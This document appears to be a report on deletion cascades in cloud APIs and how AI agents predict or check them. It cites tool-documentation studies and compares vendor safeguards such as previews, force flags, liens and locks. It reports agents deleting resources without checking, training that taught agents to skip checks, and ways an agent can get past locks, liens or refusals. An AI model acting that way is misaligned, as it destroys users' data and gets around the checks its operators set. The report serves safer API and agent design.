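More documentation isn't always better. When given the specifications for all four services at once, five of the nine models showed signs of doing worse on Linear tasks. An agent about to delete something probably needs the few paragraphs on that deletion more than the vendor's whole manual.

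In *DOCSCHISEL* (August 2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues studied which details in tool documentation matter. They found 17 kinds of information in the documentation for 24,955 tools from 14 research datasets, such as a tool's name, its parameters and examples of its use. Only two of the datasets stated the conditions or restrictions on calling a tool. None of the 17 kinds was a list of side effects.

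Adding those restrictions improved GPT-4o's success rate by 0.75 to 11.25 points in all three areas of work for which the paper reports results. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the effects varied between models. For 12 of the 17 kinds of information, a change that helped one of the three models tested failed to help another or made it perform worse. A vendor therefore can't assume that a description that works well for one agent will work well for all.

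Descriptions also influence which tool an agent chooses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. When several servers did the same job, models chose one with a good description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The study didn't test whether better descriptions help models predict consequences. If a platform describes its delete tool clearly and its archive tool badly, the clearer description could do harm by leading an agent to delete instead of archive.

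### Rules that only a reader can apply

An API description has a machine-readable schema, which software can use to reject invalid requests, and prose that only a person or a language model can interpret. In *SilentProbe* (September 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that 40.1% stated at least one constraint in prose that the schema left out.

They then sent slightly wrong requests to live services from 27 vendors. When the schema contained the constraint, the caller got an error in all 111 cases. When the constraint appeared only in the prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, meaning the service reported success but returned wrong or empty results. In one people-search service, a search for "vp" found 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" found none and gave no error.

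Twelve models also tried to use such services for ordinary tasks. One description gave a single example of a department, "executive", although the service accepted at least 17 others. In all 88 attempts, models chose a value that the service didn't recognise. After the researchers put the accepted values in the schema, models had no failures in 89 attempts. When the prose listed all the values, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. For the models, a complete list seems to have mattered more than its format. A schema also lets other software catch mistakes that the model misses.

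The study covered search parameters, not deletions, so it doesn't show that a machine-readable list of cascades would make agents safer. The authors are also connected to Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the vendors, although they checked the public API descriptions separately.

The results still matter for an agent that counts a container's contents before deleting it. If the agent searches for a user's automations with a value the service doesn't recognise, it may get an empty list and conclude that there are none. Models rarely noticed this kind of problem. Of 94 runs that ended with no results, only 11 tried a different value, and none of those 11 found the missing records. Before relying on a count of zero, an agent should repeat the search without the filter, or try it on an account known to have automations.

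Documentation can also be wrong, and some models are more easily misled than others. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues found 1,182 contradictions in 575 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for agents. Often the instructions described something that the code didn't do. On tasks designed around these contradictions, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the error in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%.

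DeepSeek did better largely because, in 56% of the runs where it had read the faulty skill, it ran into the problem and then recovered. An agent that follows a bad instruction about drawing a chart can often recover by trying again, but trying again can't undo a permanent deletion.

### Do agents check before they act?

Good documentation and accurate predictions don't help an agent that acts without checking. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,295 simulated business tasks in which the user's request is harmless but acting on it immediately sometimes causes permanent damage. The agent can't tell from the request that there is a danger, but it can find out by checking first.

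The study measures whether agents look for a danger, not whether they can predict one from documentation. When a danger was present, three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of runs. Telling them to be cautious raised that rate by about five or six percentage points for two of the models. Much larger models may behave differently.

Ordinary training made the problem worse. The researchers used a common method that rewards an agent for its average result, with a small penalty for extra steps. Since most requests were safe, checking usually brought a small penalty and no benefit, so the agents learned to skip it. After this training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 99.7% of the dangerous runs, up from 91.6%. A method that gave more weight to the worst outcomes reduced the figure to 66.5%. Agents that companies train mainly to finish tasks quickly could develop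 the same habit. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly, apparently deleting a volume without checking what it was.

### What a simulated platform can't show

Researchers have good reasons to test agents on copies of a platform, because real services change and repeated test deletions would destroy a company's files. But like an emulator, a copy built from the vendor's documentation will normally lack any cascading deletion that the vendor didn't mention.

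A high score on Agent-Diff doesn't show that an agent understands cascades, because a deletion in its simulated services removes only one object. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of real services from public specifications and compared the copies' replies with those of the originals. About a quarter of the tasks involve a deletion, and an agent fails if it changes anything it shouldn't. They treat internal side effects, such as notifications, as irrelevant because the agent can't see them. These simplifications are reasonable for testing whether an agent can complete office work.

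Such a copy could also reward the wrong prediction. Suppose deleting a user stops the user's automations, but the vendor's pages don't mention this. In a copy built from those pages, the automations keep running, so an agent that expects them to survive gets full marks, while a more careful agent that expects them to stop loses points. Training agents on the copy would teach them to treat anything the vendor doesn't mention as safe.

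Li and colleagues make a similar argument about failed searches. A simulator generates its replies from documentation, which doesn't list what it leaves out. Comparing the simulator with the real service helps only if someone tries the relevant deletion and then checks the automations. The ServiceNow studies avoid much of this problem by running their actions on the real platform, although Gupta and colleagues removed some background tables from the logs to keep the logs manageable.

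A direct test of deletion cascades would also need the real platform. Researchers could fill disposable accounts with many types of resource, including some that the vendor's pages don't mention, and ask models to list what a deletion would remove. Some models would get no documentation, some only the API reference, and some the help page as well. They would then delete the accounts and compare the predictions with what was left. The researchers would have to keep checking until the last recovery window ended.

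## How can a platform show or limit the consequences before deletion?

A platform can list what a deletion would remove, reject the deletion request while the container still holds something, or add an obstacle such as a lock or a waiting period. A list helps an agent most because the vendor's software compiles it from the container itself, so the agent has less to estimate. The other designs mostly show only that there is something to lose, and an agent with broad permissions can get past nearly all of them.

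### Listing the resources first

DigitalOcean rents out virtual servers called Droplets. A Droplet can have attached storage volumes, snapshots (saved copies) of the server or its volumes, and a reserved (fixed) IP address. DigitalOcean offers a preview call that reports what a deletion would remove without removing it. According to DigitalOcean's *pydo.droplets.list_associated_resources()* (2026), the call returns the ID, name and cost of each associated resource. Salesforce's cascade flags cover only types of record, so the agent has to count the records itself.

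A separate call destroys the server and everything on that list. DigitalOcean's *pydo.droplets.destroy_with_associated_resources_dangerous()* (2026) advises developers to get the preview first. The request must set the X-Dangerous header to true to acknowledge that the deletion is irreversible. The reply is empty, so an agent has to make another call to find out whether DigitalOcean destroyed each resource.

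DigitalOcean's preview covers only billable resources and doesn't describe the files on the server's own disk. It also omits resources the caller isn't authorised to see. Each resource type requires its own read permission, such as block_storage:read for volumes, and an agent without that permission could easily conclude that the server has no volumes.

Even a complete list can be misread. In DigitalOcean's sample reply, the same IP address appears under both "reserved_ips" and "floating_ips", so an agent that added up the entries would count five resources instead of four. The listed costs are also a poor guide to importance. The sample volume costs 10.00 and its snapshot 0.04, but the snapshot might be the only backup.

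The list can also go out of date. If a colleague attaches a volume after the preview, the call that destroys everything may destroy the new volume too. DigitalOcean has a narrower call that destroys only the resources the agent names. An agent that passes only the IDs its user has approved should leave the new volume alone, along with anything its token couldn't list. The worst result is then probably a bill for leftover storage.

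DigitalOcean doesn't require anyone to request the preview. A vendor could require it by returning a short-lived code with the list and rejecting any deletion request that lacks the code or arrives after the contents have changed.

### Making the caller empty the container

An AWS account can have many IAM (Identity and Access Management) users, which are logins for people or programs. AWS's *DeleteUser* lists nine kinds of item that a caller must remove before deleting a user through the API, including passwords, access keys, permission policies and group memberships. If any remain, the request fails with a DeleteConflict error, and the message describes what is still attached.

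AWS removes such items automatically when an administrator deletes the user in the web console. The AWS API is therefore stricter than the console, whereas on GitHub and Google Cloud the console has extra steps that the API lacks.

Sending the delete request to see what the error message lists is a dangerous way for an agent to preview a deletion, because the request succeeds if nothing is attached.

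Removing the items one by one can also cause damage before the final request. If a nightly backup program signs in with the user's access key, it stops working once the agent deletes the key, even though the user still exists. The error doesn't show that any program depends on the key. AWS keeps "last accessed" information, which can help an administrator avoid cutting off a person or program that still uses the login.

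AWS provides a script, AWSConfigRemediation-DeleteIAMUser, that gets around the API's restriction by removing all nine kinds of item and then deleting the user. An agent that can run this script can therefore still delete a user with a single request.

### Force parameters

Box's *Delete user* describes a call that fails by default if the user still owns any files. The caller can then transfer the files to someone else, or set the "force" parameter to true and delete them with the user. A successful call returns an empty reply, so an agent that uses force the first time never learns how many files it deleted, if any.

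Agents could well pick up this habit from sample code in their training data. Box's developer guide *Delete User* sets force to true in all its examples for older versions of Box's Python, .NET and Node software, but leaves it out of the examples for version 10. No published study appears to have measured how often agents set such flags unnecessarily.

Box rejects the deletion of any user who owns files, even with the force option, if the company has a retention policy or a legal hold that it hasn't fully released. Someone has to transfer the files first. This applies even if the policy is retired or never covered that user's files, according to Box's *User cannot be deleted due to retention policies*. The rule protects more data than the policies do, although an agent could still transfer private files to the wrong colleague.

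Box has changed what its default check covers. An older copy of Box's *Delete user* stated that the call would also fail if the user had been active recently or had recently joined the company from a free account. The current page doesn't mention either condition. An agent that remembered the older text might expect the call to fail for a user who was still active.

GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub, gives administrators who run their own copy two options for deleting a user. GitLab's *Delete users* explains how the options differ, and an older edition, *Deleting a user account*, lists user contributions in more detail.

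| What the user has | "Delete user" | "Delete user and contributions" |
|---|---|---|
| Personal projects | Deleted | Deleted |
| Issues, merge requests and comments | Kept under a placeholder account called Ghost User | Deleted |
| Groups with no other direct owner | Administrator can't use this option | Deleted, with all their projects |
| Commits in surviving repositories | Kept | Kept |

The first option deletes the user's personal projects, even though it sounds harmless. The second can delete other people's work. For example, if Priya is the only direct owner of a group in which 12 colleagues keep 30 projects, deleting Priya and her contributions removes all 30. GitLab warns that this option may remove more than the administrator intended.

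Administrators can also request the second option through the API. In an early code change by Zaporozhets, the API rejects the deletion of a group's sole owner unless the request sets the "hard_delete" parameter. An agent trying only to clear the error can either give the group another owner or set the parameter, which also deletes the group. Setting the parameter takes one request, and the API then reports success.

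### A sentence of warning

Businesses use Stripe to charge customers' cards. Stripe's *Delete a customer* states that the deletion is permanent and "immediately cancels any active subscriptions on the customer". The call takes only the customer's ID, and the reply confirms only that Stripe has deleted the customer.

Stripe's short warning states the consequence and, unlike Railway's warning about backups, appears in the API reference, where a developer or agent is likely to look. A developer can also copy it into a tool description.

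An agent can't tell from the sentence whether a particular customer has any subscriptions. Suppose a gym has two Stripe customer entries for the same member and asks an agent to delete the duplicate. If the agent deletes the entry with the subscription, the member's payments stop. Stripe also removes the card details, so the gym has to ask the member for them again. The agent could avoid this by checking both entries for subscriptions first.

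*Delete Customer*, from Polar, another payments company, gives a similar warning. It also tells developers to use the call only when deleting a user from their own service, and otherwise to cancel the specific subscription or revoke the specific benefit. This advice may be more useful than the warning to an agent that has chosen too large an action.

### Liens and locks

A lien, Google Cloud's lock against deleting a project, records who or what placed it and why, according to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*. An agent that can view the project can read both. The reason in Google's sample output, "testing", is too vague to be useful, but a company could write "holds tax records until 2031", which an agent couldn't learn from a list of resources.

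Google adds some liens automatically, such as those for Oracle databases. It also places one on a project if the customer allows the project's service accounts, which are logins for programs, to work on resources in other projects. That lien shows that something outside the project may depend on it, which an agent would miss if it listed only the project's contents.

A lien blocks only the deletion of the project as a whole, so an agent can still delete the databases inside it one at a time. The agent's credential may also allow it to remove the lien, because Google's Owner role includes that permission by default. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* states that an owner can remove a lien and then delete the project.

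Google's remedy is to take the Owner role away from everyday users and let them request temporary permission to remove liens, for example for an hour, with a second person's approval. The approver sees who is asking, why, and how long they want the permission, but Google's procedure doesn't include a list of the project's contents. If an agent wrongly gives "unused project" as its justification, the approver has to discover the error independently.

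Azure's equivalent is a resource lock. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, a lock overrides every user's permissions, and a lock on a resource group also covers resources added later. If even one resource in a group is locked, Azure blocks the deletion of the whole group and deletes nothing, whereas other kinds of failure can leave a group partly deleted.

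Azure's locks apply to requests that manage a resource and not to requests that use it, so an agent can empty a storage account that a lock protects from deletion. For example, Azure has two calls for deleting a file share, one of each kind. On a locked storage account, the management call fails and the other succeeds.

Locks don't prevent someone from cancelling the subscription either. Anyone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role can remove an ordinary lock. A few services, such as the data-analysis platform Azure Databricks, keep their infrastructure in a group whose lock the customer can't remove, but deleting the service still deletes the locked group.

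### Warnings about busy projects

Google writes that important projects are often deleted accidentally, partly because dependencies between projects are not always obvious. Google Cloud's *Change risk recommendations* describes a warning for anyone about to delete a heavily used project. Google looks at the project's billing and at the past 30 days of API calls, network traffic and use of Google Cloud services. For service accounts, it counts sign-ins over the past 90 days.

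An administrator can see the warning in the web console or Google's command-line tool. An API caller has to request it separately from the Recommender API, after someone has enabled that service and granted the right permissions. An agent that sends only the delete request will probably never see the warning. Querying the Recommender API first would show the agent why Google considers the project important.

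The travel agency's agent deleted autumn-pilot because it saw no logins. Recent activity is better evidence of whether a project is in use, since customers who follow links to pictures create network traffic without signing in to the project. But an archive that a company opens only for a tax audit can look idle for years, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a project is safe to delete.

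Google also flags busy projects after someone has deleted them. According to Google Cloud's *Recent change recommendations*, customers can read these warnings for a whole organisation through the command line or the API. They can also have Google log each warning, but logging is off by default and costs extra. A company that rarely checks the warnings could learn of a mistaken deletion too late to recover the project's stored files.

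### Limits and delays

AWS lets an organisation close up to 250 member accounts in 30 days, or more if the organisation is very large. AWS had earlier published a lower limit, which stayed on one page until AWS corrected it in June 2026, according to its *Document history for the Account Management User Guide*.

The current limit would let an agent close every account at a company with 200 member accounts, but two other limits would slow the agent down a little. AWS allows only three closures to be in progress at once and accepts about one closure request every 20 seconds. Closing all 200 accounts would therefore take at least 66 minutes, during which someone might notice and stop the agent.

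The old limit protected small customers much better, but it also annoyed them. A customer with 15 accounts reported in the forum thread *30 day limit* that they could close only two a month and expected the job to take half a year. AWS support refused to raise the limit.

Soft deletion also delays the loss, but only where it applies. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, originally didn't cover deletions through the API. Soft deletion doesn't help an agent predict what will be lost.

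### What the safeguards cost

Many companies run scripts that depend on deletions going through without interruption. A software company might create 50 test users every night and delete them in the morning. If the vendor started refusing to delete users who own files, the script would fail and the test accounts would pile up. The company would probably then set "force" on every deletion, which would remove the protection from real users as well. Vendors provide for such scripts. Stripe's command-line tool, for example, shows a warning before a deletion but has a flag to skip the warning.

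Deletion locks can disrupt services that remove resources automatically. Azure's backup service keeps up to 18 restore points for a virtual machine and deletes old ones to make room. If someone puts a deletion lock on the group that holds them, the service can't delete the old ones and backups fail. Deletion locks can also stop some machine-learning clusters from removing unused computers, so the customer pays for more than it needs.

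A safeguard can also keep blocking deletion after it is no longer needed. In *Cannot delete project due to Dialogflow V1 agent lien*, a Google Cloud customer could not delete a project because of a lien left by a product that Google had since retired. The advice in the thread was to ask Google's support team to remove the lien.

Deleted projects and accounts still count towards a customer's quota during the recovery window. A deleted Google Cloud project counts towards the project limit until its 30-day window ends, and a closed AWS account counts until AWS closes it permanently. AWS's default maximum is 10 accounts, so a customer at the limit may have to wait up to 90 days, or ask for a higher limit, before creating a replacement.

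Privacy law can also require quick deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and it must do so without undue delay. There are exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims. A long recovery window or a lock that nobody can remove could make it harder to comply. Polar's customer deletion call partly addresses this by keeping the customer's information for past orders unless the caller sets "anonymize" to true.

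These drawbacks apply mainly to designs that block or delay a deletion. A preview is a separate call, so a vendor can add one without breaking existing scripts, and it delays an urgent erasure by only a few seconds. For platforms that don't have a preview, it is therefore the easiest safeguard to justify.

### The designs compared

| Design | Example | What an agent can learn, and when | Remaining gap |
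|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | DigitalOcean servers | ID, name and cost of each associated resource, on request | Omits free resources and any the token can't list; can go out of date; the agent can skip it |
| Refusal | AWS IAM users | Which items are still attached, after a failed attempt | Deletes at once if nothing is attached; doesn't show which programs use the login |
| Force parameter | Box and GitLab users | That the user owns files or a group, after a failed attempt | Reveals nothing if the agent sets the flag the first time |
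| One-line warning | Stripe customers | That subscriptions end too, from the API reference | Doesn't show whether this customer has any |
| Lien or lock | Google Cloud projects, Azure resources | That the container is protected, and sometimes why, on request or after a failed attempt | Owners can remove most of them; an agent can still delete data inside |
| Activity warning | Google Cloud projects | Whether the project was busy in the past 30 days, on request | Misses important data that people rarely use |
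| Closure limit | AWS member accounts | Nothing about the contents; an error once it reaches the limit | Allows at least 250 closures in 30 days |
| Soft deletion | Google Cloud projects | Nothing about the contents | Some contents go early; someone has to notice in time |
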